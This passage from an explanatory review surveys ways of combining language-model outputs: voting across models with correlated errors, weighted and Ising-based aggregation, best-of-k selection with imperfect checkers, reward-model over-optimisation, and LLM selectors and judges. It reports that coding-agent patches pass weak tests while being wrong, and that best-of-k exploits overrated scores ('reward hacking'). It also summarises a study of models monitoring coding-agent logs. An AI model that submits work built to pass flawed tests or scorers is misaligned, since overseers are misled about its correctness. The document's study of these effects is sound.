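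Some of the shared errors may be mistakes in the answer key. On one question, all four models chose the same option, but the key listed another. The agreement also depended partly on the options' letters rather than their content. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, GPT-4.1 mini's most common answer had the same content in every order on only 35% of them. The GPT-4.1 models are not reasoning models, so the exact rates may not apply to current reasoning models.

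### Does mixing models help?

Runs of one model share its weaknesses. Using several models helps more when their mistakes differ more. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared over 350 models. On a set of four-option questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another set, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

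Models from the same company made more similar errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Kim and colleagues note that a study by Goel and colleagues from the same year also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. That study also took account of the probability a model gives each option. In Kohli's panel, the models in each of the three most correlated pairs came from different developers.

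When models make the same mistakes, a vote among them can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%.

At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a multiple-choice test inflates this kind of ceiling because some model will often pick the right option by luck. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave many models the same 79 GPQA questions with and without the answer options. The models all got the same 10 questions wrong without the options, but there was no question they all got wrong with them.

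Chen also separated the effect of models making different mistakes from the effect of their differing in ability. Across all 455 possible trios from a pool of 15 models, a majority vote scored on average 10 percentage points below the trio's best member on a hard benchmark, and 2 points below on an easier mix, because weaker models outvoted stronger ones. Chen then took models of similar accuracy and compared three attempts from different models with three attempts from the best single model. Errors had a correlation of 0.42 between models and 0.80 between runs of the same model. The attempts from different models scored 2.7 points higher on average. On a mathematics benchmark, where the models' errors were more alike, the gain was 2 points and could have been chance.

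Low correlation doesn't make up for low accuracy. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard identity to show why. If two models have error rates e₁ and e₂ and their errors have correlation c, both are wrong on a share of questions equal to

e₁e₂ + c · √(e₁(1 − e₁) · e₂(1 − e₂)).

If a model and its partner are each wrong 10% of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.4, both are wrong on 4.6% of questions. If the partner is instead wrong 30% of the time and the correlation is only 0.2, both are wrong on about 5.8%.

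The same thing happened when 15 open models judged whether claims were true. Gorbett and colleagues used a simple trained classifier to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. The correlation was 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families, but the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower for different-family pairs, at 8.9% compared with 9.8%. With another type of classifier, the share was higher for different-family pairs, at 8.9% compared with 8.4%.

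Correlations between pairs can also understate how often a large group fails together. Chen found that 67 language models all failed on 5.2% of a set of competition-mathematics problems, while statistical models fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted about 2%. That difference is based on only 17 problems.

Mixing models has a clearer advantage when the outputs are numerical ratings. In Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026), 16 models rated 2,904 logs of coding agents for the severity of any harm, from 1 to 10. Averaging the ratings of different models consistently beat averaging several ratings from one model. Averaging one model's ratings cancels its random variation but not its bias, whereas averaging a harsh judge's ratings with a lenient judge's partly offsets the bias of each. In a vote, wrong answers don't offset each other in this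 way, but the right answer can win if the wrong votes are split.

Apollo Research found correlations of up to 0.78 between the rating errors of models from the same family, and the best teams all combined models from different families. The best single model's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the reference ratings, and the best team of three, chosen after the results were known, reached only 0.92. The reference ratings came from a pipeline of several language models, so they may favour teams that resemble that pipeline.

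### Weighting the votes

When models differ in accuracy, the better ones should have more say. For questions with m options, Ai and colleagues give a model with accuracy x the weight

ln((m − 1) · x/(1 − x)).

With four options, a model that is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 3.3 and one that is right 60% of the time gets 1.5, so the stronger model outvotes two of the weaker ones but not three. Ai and colleagues prove that no other rule is more accurate on average if the voters are independent given the correct answer. Repeated runs of one model all get the same weight, so the rule becomes an ordinary majority vote.

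These weights depend on each model's accuracy, which normally takes questions with known answers to measure. Ai and colleagues also estimate it without an answer key, from how often the models agree with each other over many questions. A related rule, *inverse surprising popularity*, uses these patterns of agreement directly. Suppose models A and B are always right, and C and D always guess between yes and no. On one question A and B answer yes while C and D answer no, so an ordinary vote is tied. The rule works as follows:

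1. From answers to many other questions, a program estimates how often each model gives each answer when another model answers yes or no. A and B always agree, while C and D match any other model half the time.
2. For each model, the program computes how likely a yes would be if another model had given the opposite of its actual answer, and averages this over the other three models. The four averages add up to 1.67 expected votes for yes, which leaves 2.33 for no.
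3. It subtracts the expected votes from the actual ones and picks the answer with the largest result. Yes has 2 − 1.67 = 0.33 and no has 2 − 2.33 = −0.33, so yes wins.

The rule effectively gives A and B credit for agreeing more often than they would by guessing. This is sound if their errors are independent, but two models with the same misconceptions would also agree often and get the same credit. Ai and colleagues extend their proofs to questions of varying difficulty, but they assume that no wrong option is ever more likely to be chosen than the right one, which rules out misleading questions.

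The measured gains are small. With GPT-4o and three smaller open models on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, a plain vote scored 89.3%, inverse surprising popularity 90.0% and the estimated weights 90.4%, all below the best single model's 91.0%. On two sets of two-option questions, both methods gained between 0.5 and 1.5 points over a plain vote and narrowly beat the best single model. Both methods need a fixed list of options and a large batch of questions answered by the same models.

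Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, model the dependence itself. An Ising model, originally a model of magnets, describes many two-way choices that influence each other. Let vⱼ be 1 if judge j votes yes and 0 if it votes no. For each possible true label, the probability of a set of votes is proportional to

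exp(Σ hⱼvⱼ + Σ wᵢⱼvᵢvⱼ),

where the second sum runs over pairs of judges. The number hⱼ sets how readily judge j votes yes, and wᵢⱼ is positive if judges i and j tend to vote yes together. A program fits these numbers for both labels and picks the label that is more probable given the votes. This lets it discount the agreement of judges that habitually vote alike.

Dependence between judges can even provide information that no single vote does. Suppose that when the true label is yes, the judges copy each other, so most give the same answer, which is equally likely to be yes or no. When the true label is no, they vote at random. Each judge is right half the time and a majority vote is useless, but a lopsided vote in either direction indicates that the true label is yes.

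Balasubramanian and colleagues tested the method with six models as judges:

| Task | Plain vote | Weighted vote | Ising model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a passage answer a question? | 80% | 82% | 90% |
| Is a comment toxic? | 69% | 72% | 79% |
| Is a summary accurate? | 60% | 61% | 68% |

The method needs no correct labels, but these results used 1,000 to 3,000 unlabelled items per task. With six judges, the method must fit 21 numbers for each label, and that count grows roughly with the square of the number of judges. The tested version handles only yes-or-no judgments.

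Kohli's results with weighted votes were less encouraging. Weighting the nine models by their accuracy on labelled items added at most 0.2 points on any of four datasets. A rule that also used the correlations helped on one dataset but did worse than a plain vote on another. On three of the four, the best single model beat the plain vote by 2.5 to 6.5 points. Balasubramanian and colleagues' main comparison leaves out the best single judge, so we can't tell from it whether the Ising model would have beaten that judge.

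## When does picking the highest-scoring attempt work?

Unlike a majority vote, best-of-k selection can return a correct answer that appears in only one of a hundred attempts, if the scorer ranks that attempt highest.

A proof checker comes closest to a perfect scorer. It is a program that reads a proof written in a formal language, such as Lean, and accepts it only if every step is valid. It never accepts an invalid proof, so one accepted attempt is enough, and best-of-k can reach pass@k. (The guarantee covers only the formal statement. If someone has translated the problem into Lean wrongly, the checker will accept a valid proof of the wrong statement.)

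A checker that rejects some correct attempts does less harm than one that accepts incorrect ones. Suppose each attempt is correct with probability p and the checker accepts a correct attempt with probability t, perhaps because it runs out of time on long proofs. The chance that at least one correct attempt is accepted after k attempts is 1 − (1 − pt)^k. If t is one half, reaching a given success rate takes about twice as many attempts, but the rate still approaches 100% as k grows.

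### A ceiling that more attempts cannot raise

Most checkers also accept some wrong attempts, which are called *false positives*. Let f be the probability that the checker accepts a wrong attempt. Each attempt is then correct and accepted with probability pt, and wrong and accepted with probability (1 − p)f. A pass/fail checker gives all accepted attempts the same score, so best-of-k can only pick one of them at random. The probability that this pick is correct is

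pt / (pt + (1 − p)f).

The formula does not include the number of attempts, k, because making more attempts increases the number of correct and wrong answers accepted in the same proportion. With p = 0.2, t = 0.95 and f = 0.1, the formula gives 0.19/(0.19 + 0.08), or about 70%.

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the accuracy for any k: it is this ceiling multiplied by the probability that the checker accepts at least one of the k attempts. For the same example:

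| | k = 1 | k = 5 | k = 10 | k = 20 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one attempt is correct | 20% | 67% | 89% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| Best-of-k returns a correct attempt | 19% | 56% | 67% | 70% | 70% |

False positives matter less when k is small. Iyengar proves that they lower accuracy by at most k times f, compared with a checker that has the same t and no false positives. With f = 0.001 and k = 10, the loss is at most one percentage point.

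The ceiling is simpler when written as odds. The odds that an accepted attempt is correct are

p/(1 − p) × t/f,

so the checker multiplies the model's own odds by t/f, which is 9.5 in the example. Cutting f from 10% to 1% raises the ceiling from 70% to 96%, while raising t from 95% to 100% adds only about one point. The model's own success rate matters just as much. If p is 2% instead of 20%, the same checker gives a ceiling of only 16%, so a checker that works well on easy tasks can be almost useless on hard ones.

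Rejecting correct attempts does matter when there are few others to choose from. Iyengar analysed patches (proposed code changes) that a coding agent wrote for SWE-bench Verified issues. A language model had estimated the probability that each patch was correct. With one attempt per issue, discarding patches rated below 0.5 cut the share of issues solved from 32.5% to 25.1%.

### Tests that accept wrong programs

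*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) measured how often ordinary unit tests accept wrong programs on two sets of short Python tasks, HumanEval (the benchmark from the Codex paper) and MBPP. Programs counted as accepted if they passed the original tests, and extended versions with many additional hidden tests showed which of them were correct. One faulty program was meant to return only the positive numbers in a list but also turned decimals into whole numbers. It passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

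Programs that passed the original tests were wrong more often when they came from weaker models. For several models, even the programs that passed were correct less often than a single unchecked attempt by GPT-4o, then a leading model. Those models could not have matched GPT-4o by making more attempts and using these tests to choose among them. Much of the effect came from some tasks with poor tests.

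In the same data, Iyengar found that the tests were better at catching weak models' mistakes than strong models'. The probability of accepting a wrong program, f, rose from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a small early model, to 31% for GPT-4o. This may be because a strong model's mistakes are subtler. Weak models can still have lower ceilings because they write far more wrong programs for the tests to accept. For example, if the weak model is right 5% of the time and the strong one 85%, and the tests accept every correct program, these values of f give ceilings of 78% and 95%.

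Tests for larger tasks also let many errors through. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) re-examined 11,041 patches from the top 30 agents on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard, all of which had passed the benchmark's tests. They had a language model write extra tests for code that the original tests did not reach. The model also wrote deliberately faulty patches that passed the existing tests, and then wrote tests to catch them. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 patches (20%), and the top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

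In one case, the code had to convert a database password to text before passing it on. The original test used only a password that was already text, so 25 patches without the conversion passed. Stronger tests can also be too strict and reject a correct patch that works differently from the reference solution. Yu and colleagues looked for such tests and loosened them, but the 20% may still include some correct patches.

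Not all tests are this weak. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) has models repair bugs in existing programs. On one set of single-bug programs, 216 patches passed the tests but differed from the reference solution. A check of all 216 found only four wrong.

Outside benchmarks, a coding agent often has to write its own tests. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) pairs 619 software tasks with correct and incorrect patches to measure how often such tests accept correct patches and reject incorrect ones, which amounts to measuring t and f. Agent-written tests can accept incorrect patches because they check too little, or reject correct ones because they require one particular way of fixing the bug.

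### When a wrong answer is worse than none

So far, a wrong answer has counted the same as no answer, but in practice a hidden bug can do more harm than an unsolved task. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1, no answer is worth 0, and a wrong answer is worth −c. Accepting an attempt is then better on average than giving no answer only if the odds that it is correct are greater than c. In the example above these odds are 0.19 to 0.08, or about 2.4, so if a wrong answer is worth −4, it is best not to try at all.

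When tasks vary in difficulty, the best limit on attempts can be a moderate number, even though on any single task more attempts either keep helping or never help. Suppose that the model is right 50% of the time on half the tasks and 1% of the time on the rest, with the same checker as before (t = 0.95 and f = 0.1), and that it stops at the first accepted attempt. The accepted answer is wrong 24% of the time when it comes on the first attempt and 90% of the time when it comes on the tenth, because nearly all the easy tasks have an accepted answer by then. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a correct one does good, the best limit is three attempts per task. With a limit of ten, the average net benefit is only half as large, even if the attempts are free.

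Stroebl and colleagues found this pattern on HumanEval. They tried several penalties for a wrong program, and at a penalty of 4 the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models in the main comparison. When the penalty was low, the best limit was much higher for some models because their share of false positives grew more slowly. The paper gives no intuitive reason for this difference in growth. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) reports a similar effect in mathematics. When human experts re-checked accepted answers, the share of false positives was higher for problems that had needed more attempts. LLM judges that re-checked the same answers underestimated that share.

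### Does asking the checker again help?

When the checker is a language model, one possible remedy is to run it several times on each attempt and take the majority verdict. The ceiling depends on t/f, so this helps only if it raises the acceptance rate of correct attempts by a larger factor than that of wrong ones.

Iyengar tested whether repeated judging improves selection, using eight LLM judges that each accepted or rejected one attempt at a time. On MATH-500, a set of competition math problems, taking the majority of nine calls raised the acceptance of correct answers from 93.1% to 95.5% and of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%, so final accuracy hardly changed. A third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight judges, so extra calls mostly repeated the same mistakes. On GPQA, the science benchmark, the extra calls cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter.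 Accuracy rose by 1.2 points with four attempts per question and by 4.8 points with 64.

### Graded scores: why accuracy rises and then falls

A trained reward model gives each attempt a numerical score instead of a pass or fail. As k grows, the accuracy of best-of-k depends more on how reliable the highest scores are, and these can be less reliable than scores in the middle of the range.

Suppose that a model's attempts at one question fall into three groups:

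- 30% are correct and score 0.8.
- 69% are wrong and score 0.4.
- 1% are wrong but look excellent and score 0.95.

Suppose each attempt independently has a 30% chance of being correct and a 1% chance of being wrong but overrated, meaning that it scores higher than any correct attempt. All other wrong attempts score lower than any correct one. The scorer then ranks a correct attempt above a wrong one in nearly 99% of comparisons. Best-of-k selection succeeds if the k attempts include at least one correct attempt and no overrated ones, which has probability 0.99^k − 0.69^k. This is 30% for one attempt and 88% for ten, but only 37% for a hundred and less than 1% for five hundred. Researchers call this decline *over-optimisation* or *reward hacking*.

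Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove a bound that contains both the rise and the fall. Let ε² be the average squared difference between an attempt's score and its true quality, taken over the model's ordinary attempts, with both measured from 0 to 1. Let C be the *coverage coefficient*, which is large when the model rarely produces good answers. If the aim is simply a correct answer, C can be taken as 1/p. Leaving out constant factors and a logarithm, best-of-k falls short of the ideal by at most

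C/k + √(k · ε²),

once k is large enough compared with C.

The C/k part is the risk that no attempt is good enough, and it shrinks as k grows. The other part is the harm from scoring errors. An output can be selected only if it is among the k attempts, so selection makes any particular output at most k times as likely. The average squared error of the selected attempts is therefore at most k · ε², and their average error is at most √k · ε. A scorer that is accurate on typical attempts may still make large errors on the selected ones, because best-of-k favors unusual attempts.

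With C = 5 and ε = 0.01, the expression is 0.53 for k = 10, 0.15 for k = 100, 0.32 for k = 1,000 and 1.0 for k = 10,000. The expression leaves out constants, so only the shape of the curve is meaningful. The best k grows roughly as (C/ε)^(2/3), so it is worth taking more attempts when the scorer is more accurate. But C and ε vary from question to question, and a user rarely knows either.

Huang and colleagues also prove that, for any k, there are cases in which best-of-k does lose about √(k · ε²), so the fall is not just a product of a loose bound. There are also cases in which no choice of k brings the loss much below ε^(2/3). No method can guarantee a loss much smaller than ε · √C, but for small ε this limit is substantially lower than ε^(2/3).

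For questions with right or wrong answers, best-of-k does better than this worst case. The chance of having no correct attempt shrinks exponentially with k rather than as 1/k, so a modest number of attempts is enough. With a well-chosen k, best-of-k comes close to the best possible guarantee. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025), by contrast, describes a prompt so hard that the extra attempts are nearly all bad. Adding a bad attempt can only make a bad selection more likely.

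### Limiting the influence of the top score

*Inference-time pessimism*, the method that Huang and colleagues propose, puts a fixed limit on how much selection can favour any attempt, whatever the value of k. It works as follows:

1. A program scores k attempts and uses the scores to compute a cutoff, λ. A setting called β determines how selective the cutoff is.
2. It goes through the attempts in order. It skips any with a score below λ and accepts any other with probability (score − λ)/(1 − λ), if the highest possible score is 1.
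3. It returns the first attempt that it accepts. If it accepts none, it returns one extra attempt without looking at the score.

The cutoff is the λ at which the average of max(0, score − λ) over the attempts equals β. In the example with three groups, setting β to 0.0945 gives a cutoff of 0.5. The program then accepts a correct attempt with probability 0.6, an overrated one with probability 0.9 and an ordinary wrong one never. Accepted correct attempts make up 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 of all attempts and accepted overrated ones 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009, so an accepted attempt is correct 95% of the time. Generating more attempts doesn't lower this figure, because overrated attempts remain rare and the program no longer searches for the highest score.

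With the right β, the method's loss is at most about ε · √C, which matches the best that any method can guarantee. The ideal β depends on C and ε, so someone has to tune it, but the loss from a poor choice doesn't increase as k grows.

In the experiments, pessimism clearly beat best-of-k mainly when the scorer was weak. Phi-3-Mini, a small model, answered GSM8K problems with 8,192 attempts each. With the weakest of four reward models, best-of-k lowered accuracy by 5.6% compared with a single attempt, while pessimism raised it by 0.9%. With the strongest, best-of-k raised accuracy by 13.1% and pessimism by 12.4%. On the harder MATH problems, pessimism ranged from tying best-of-k to leading it by five points, with a margin of error of about four points on each figure. Many of the differences were not statistically significant, and using the best β for each comparison favored pessimism. Huang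 and colleagues suspect that the gaps were small because answers in every task were either right or wrong.

### Votes weighted by score

A weighted vote uses both the scores and the number of attempts that agree. *Optimal Aggregation of LLM and PRM Signals for Efficient Test-Time Scaling* (Kuang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) derives the best weights under some simplifying assumptions.

Suppose that there are m possible answers and that the model is right with probability q. Take one candidate answer and assume that it is the true one. Every attempt that gave it is then correct and every other attempt is wrong, which determines how probable the observed answers and scores are. Repeating this for each candidate shows which of them makes the observations most probable. If the attempts are independent, the probabilities multiply, so their logarithms add up. The winner is the candidate whose attempts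 have the largest total weight, where each attempt's weight is

ln(probability of its score if correct / probability of its score if wrong) + ln((m − 1) · q/(1 − q)).

The second logarithm is the weight that Ai and colleagues derived for a voter with accuracy q. The first adjusts that weight for the attempt's score.

In the seating problem, eight attempts gave four votes for 42, three for 36 and one for 40. Suppose that, on earlier questions with known answers, correct attempts were four times as likely as wrong ones to score above 0.8, and wrong attempts were four times as likely as correct ones to score below 0.7. With three possible answers and q = 0.4, each high-scoring attempt then has a weight of 1.67 and each low-scoring one a weight of −1.10. The three attempts for 36, the correct answer, all scored high, so their weights add up to 5.0. The single high-scoring attempt for 40 gives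 it 1.7, and the four low-scoring attempts for 42 give it −4.4. Adding up the raw scores also favoured 36, but only narrowly.

The negative weights matter because, when raw scores serve as weights, each bad attempt still adds a little to its answer's total, so a wrong answer can win if it is repeated often enough. *Best-of-Majority* (Di, Ji and colleagues, 2025) proves that voting weighted by raw scores can fail even if every score is exactly right. For example, suppose the best answer deserves a score of 1 and appears in 20% of attempts, while a half-right answer deserves 0.5 and appears in 50%. Averaged over all attempts, the best answer gets 0.20 and the half-right answer gets 0.25, so the half-right answer wins.

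Kuang and colleagues' proof assumes that all wrong answers are equally likely, which rules out the popular wrong answers that make ordinary votes fail. It also requires knowing how scores are distributed for correct and wrong attempts, which varies a lot between questions. In practice, the method that worked best for them gave each attempt a weight of ln(s/(1 − s)) − ln(b/(1 − b)), where s is the attempt's score and b is the score at which the weight changes from negative to positive. They chose b for each pair of model and scorer using about 1,000 questions with known answers.

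The scorers were *process reward models*, which rate the steps of a solution as well as its result. The table gives the average accuracy of five small models on MATH problems with 32 attempts each:

| Scorer | Best-of-32 | Majority vote | Vote weighted by raw score | Vote with calibrated weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-PRM800K-7B | 52.7% | 57.1% | 57.4% | 57.6% |
| Llama3.1-Mistral-8B | 58.3% | 57.1% | 59.4% | 62.6% |
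| Qwen-PRM-7B | 61.8% | 57.1% | 60.8% | 63.3% |

With the weakest of these scorers, best-of-k did worse than ignoring the scores, and calibrated weights were hardly better than a plain vote. Calibration helped most with the better scorers. With another scorer, Skywork-PRM-1.5B, best-of-k was slightly ahead of the calibrated vote for three of the five models. Calibrated weights fitted on one subject, such as law or chemistry, still gave a small gain over raw scores on other subjects.

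### Majority of the Bests

Repeating best-of-k with new attempts might give a different answer. *Majority of the Bests* (Rakhsha, Madan and colleagues, 2025) reports a mathematics question on which a single attempt was right 30% of the time and best-of-k was right less than 80% of the time, even for large k. But if best-of-k returns the same answer in most repetitions, a vote among the repetitions can identify that answer almost with certainty.

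Repeating the procedure from scratch would be expensive, so Rakhsha and colleagues reuse the same attempts:

1. A model makes k attempts, and a scorer rates each one.
2. A program draws m attempts at random from the k, putting each back before drawing the next, and notes the answer with the highest score.
3. It repeats this about 10,000 times, which takes little computation because it needs no new attempts or scores.
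4. It returns the answer that won most often.

The number of attempts in each draw, m, determines whether the method behaves more like majority voting or best-of-k. With m = 1, it is a majority vote. With m = k, the top-scoring attempt appears in at least 63% of the draws and is selected in each of those, so the result is the same as for best-of-k. Rakhsha and colleagues recommend setting m to the square root of k, or using a procedure that picks a value at which the results are stable.

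For the eight attempts at the seating problem, the square root rounds down to 2:

| | 36 (correct) | 40 | 42 |
|---|---|---|---|
| m = 1 | 38% | 13% | 50% |
| m = 2 | 52% | 23% | 25% |
| m = 8 | 34% | 66% | under 1% |

With draws of two, the overrated attempt is usually absent, and the three good attempts beat the four that forgot about the band.

Rakhsha and colleagues compared the methods in 30 combinations of model, scorer and benchmark, with 128 attempts per question, and Majority of the Bests did better than best-of-k in 25. These are the results for Qwen2.5-3B with a reward model called GRM:

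| Benchmark | Best-of-128 | Majority vote | Vote weighted by raw score | Majority of the Bests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 64.0% | 66.4% | 67.5% | 70.0% |
| MMLU-Pro, mathematics | 66.1% | 65.6% | 64.4% | 69.3% |
| MMLU-Pro, chemistry | 49.0% | 52.5% | 53.1% | 56.5% |
| GSM8K | 81.0% | 80.4% | 81.3% | 82.9% |
| CommonsenseQA | 77.7% | 76.2% | 54.9% | 77.4% |

Negative raw scores may explain the weighted vote's collapse on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. With negative scores, each additional vote for an answer would lower its total.

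Majority of the Bests improves most on best-of-k when the model and the scorer are good enough to make the correct answer the most frequent winner, but not the winner every time. It does worse than best-of-k when the scorer is accurate but the model is rarely right, because a small draw often misses the few correct attempts. If a wrong answer is the most frequent winner, Majority of the Bests will almost always return it, while best-of-k sometimes picks a correct answer by luck.

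### Best-of-Majority

Di and colleagues combine counting and scoring more simply. Their method, Best-of-Majority, discards every answer whose share of the attempts is below a threshold α and returns the remaining answer with the highest score. In their experiments, they score each answer by averaging the scores of all the attempts that gave it.

In the seating problem, a threshold of 20% removes the answer 40, which only one of the eight attempts gave. Of the remaining answers, 36 has an average score of 0.85 and 42 has an average score of 0.59, so the method returns 36.

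The threshold works because a scorer can be badly wrong about a rare answer without much effect on its average error. If an answer makes up a share α of all attempts and its score is wrong by an amount d, it contributes α · d² to the average squared error ε², so d can't be larger than ε/√α. This limit is tight for common answers, but for an answer that appears once in ten thousand attempts it can be too loose to rule out any error. Di and colleagues prove that with a suitable threshold, the loss does not grow with the number of attempts, and that no method can do much better in the worst case. The threshold in their proof is three quarters of the correct answer's share, which a user doesn't know and has to guess.

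The experiments used Qwen3-4B, a small model from 2025, and a reward model trained for mathematics. With 500 attempts at each MATH-500 problem, best-of-k scored 83.6% and a majority vote 86.4%. Best-of-Majority scored between 86.0% and 87.4%, depending on the threshold, so it beat the majority vote by at most one point. The lowest threshold, 0.3%, removes only answers that appear once in the 500 attempts, and removing them raised accuracy from 83.6% to 86.0%. Most of best-of-k's disadvantage on this benchmark therefore came from one-off answers with inflated scores.

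The lead was larger on AIME problems from 2024, where the most common answer was wrong more often. As the number of attempts rose from 100 to 2,000, best-of-k tended to become less accurate, the accuracy of majority voting stayed low, and that of Best-of-Majority held steady. From 200 attempts on, Best-of-Majority was the most accurate of the three.

A threshold also removes correct answers that are rare. Brown and colleagues found mathematics problems on which 1% of attempts or fewer were correct. A threshold of 1.5% would discard most of the correct answers to those problems, and only best-of-k with a very accurate scorer could find them. None of these combinations helps when a wrong answer is both common and highly scored, which can happen when a flawed attempt looks more convincing than a sound one.

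## What does a model that reads all the attempts add?

An aggregator can find the step where two attempts diverge and work out which of them got it right. A majority vote uses only the final answers. A scorer may read the reasoning too, but it scores each attempt separately, so it can't use disagreements between them.

*The Majority is not always right* (Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a mathematics competition. Someone makes up an amount from 1-, 10- and 25-cent coins, always taking the largest coin that still fits. The task is to count the amounts from 1 to 1,000 cents for which this method uses as few coins as possible. (It fails for 30 cents, where it takes a 25 and five 1s instead of three 10s.) Only one of eight attempts was correct, so the right answer could at best have tied in a vote. That attempt found 390 amounts where the method fails, which leaves 610.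 Another attempt found 750 failures and 950 successes, although there are only 1,000 amounts. The model that read all the attempts detected that the two counts disagreed, worked through the first one again and returned 610.

### Choosing from a numbered list

The simplest method is to paste all the attempts into one prompt and ask a model for the best one. *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (Toshniwal, Ficek and colleagues, 2026) uses such a prompt, called *GenSelect*, which contains the problem and a numbered list of attempts. The model analyses the attempts and ends with the number of its choice. Universal self-consistency instead has the model pick the attempt most consistent with the rest, so it is closer to a vote.

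Small models are bad at this without training. Toshniwal and colleagues gave the prompt to three Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They then trained two copies of the smallest by *reinforcement learning*, in which a program rewards successful outputs and adjusts the model to make them more likely. One copy was trained on 37,000 mathematics problems that the 1.7B model solved less than half the time. Each prompt contained 2 to 16 attempts, of which at least one and at most half were correct, and the program rewarded the model for choosing a correct one. The other copy was trained on programming problems, where unit tests determined which attempts were correct.

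The table gives accuracy with eight attempts by Qwen3-1.7B. HMMT is the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament, and LiveCodeBench is a set of programming problems.

| | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 45.4% | 37.9% | 25.0% | 33.5% |
| Majority vote | 63.3% | 52.6% | 25.0% | – |
| Untrained 1.7B selector | 48.8% | 38.3% | 26.7% | 34.7% |
| Untrained 4B selector | 61.3% | 53.8% | 34.2% | 39.7% |
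| Untrained 8B selector | 65.8% | 55.4% | 38.8% | 41.2% |
| 1.7B selector trained on mathematics | 65.0% | 54.2% | 36.3% | 36.5% |
| 1.7B selector trained on code | 57.1% | 44.6% | 26.3% | 36.8% |
| Pass@8 | 70.0% | 60.0% | 53.3% | 45.6% |

On the two AIME sets, the untrained 1.7B selector did little better than a single attempt and far worse than majority voting. After training on mathematics, it did almost as well as a model nearly five times its size.

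The training also carried over to attempts by a stronger model. With eight attempts by Qwen3-8B on HMMT 2025, the mathematics selector scored 56.3%, compared with 50.0% for a vote. Pass@8 was 56.7%, so the selector almost always found a correct attempt when there was one. On the AIME sets it beat the vote by about two points, which is less than one problem out of 30.

Selection among programs improved much less. With the 8B model's programs, the better of the two trained selectors scored 56.5%, compared with 55.8% for a single attempt and 67.0% for pass@8. Toshniwal and colleagues suggest two reasons. Unit tests sometimes pass a faulty program or fail a sound one, so the rewards were less reliable than in mathematics. Choosing a program also means checking edge cases, running time and implementation details as well as the main idea. A model that reads all the attempts would be most useful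 for code, where a plain vote isn't available.

### Comparing attempts in pairs

An LLM judge can also compare two attempts at a time, which keeps each prompt short. A knockout tournament like the one Chen, Pan and colleagues studied takes seven comparisons for eight attempts.

Suppose the judge picks the correct attempt from a mixed pair 80% of the time, independently each time. A single correct attempt among eight has to win three matches, so it comes through with probability 0.8³, or 51%. If seven attempts are correct and one is wrong, the wrong one has to win three matches at 20% each, so the knockout succeeds 99.2% of the time. The table compares this with majority voting, for a random draw and with tied votes broken at random:

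| Correct attempts out of eight | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knockout | 51% | 74% | 86% | 92% | 99.2% |
| Vote, if the wrong answers are all the same | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| Vote, if the wrong answers are all different | 13% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The knockout does best where wrong answers repeat. In the seating problem, three of the eight attempts were correct, but the vote went to 42, a wrong answer given by four. This judge would have found a correct attempt 86% of the time. A vote is usually better when the wrong answers scatter, and it needs no judge.

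A short formula shows what each round contributes. If each entrant is correct with probability p and the judge is right about mixed pairs with probability q, then a match has a correct winner when both entrants are correct (probability p²) or when the pair is mixed and the judge gets it right (probability 2p(1 − p)q). The sum can be rewritten as

p + p(1 − p)(2q − 1).

With p = 0.3 and q = 0.8, the success rate rises from 30% to 43%, 57% and then 72% over three rounds. The rate rises with each round when q is above one half and falls when q is below it, so a judge that is worse than chance on a question lowers the success rate further as the number of attempts grows.

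In practice, the independence assumption is too optimistic, because a judge that misreads an argument once will probably misread it again. As an extreme case, suppose the judge always prefers correct attempts on 80% of questions and wrong ones on the other 20%. With seven correct attempts out of eight, the knockout succeeds 80% of the time instead of 99.2%, because the one wrong attempt wins every match on the bad questions. A lone correct attempt does better than before (80% instead of 51%), but repeating the comparisons can't raise that figure. If the errors were independent, taking the majority of five comparisons would make each match 94% reliable, and the lone correct attempt would win the knockout 84% of the time. The bound that Chen, Pan and colleagues proved relies on this kind of repetition.

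A round robin compares every attempt with every other and returns the one with the most wins. This takes 28 comparisons for eight attempts, but one wrong verdict no longer eliminates a correct attempt. With the same judge, a lone correct attempt wins an average of 5.6 of its seven matches, while each wrong attempt wins an average of 3.2 if matches between two wrong attempts are even.

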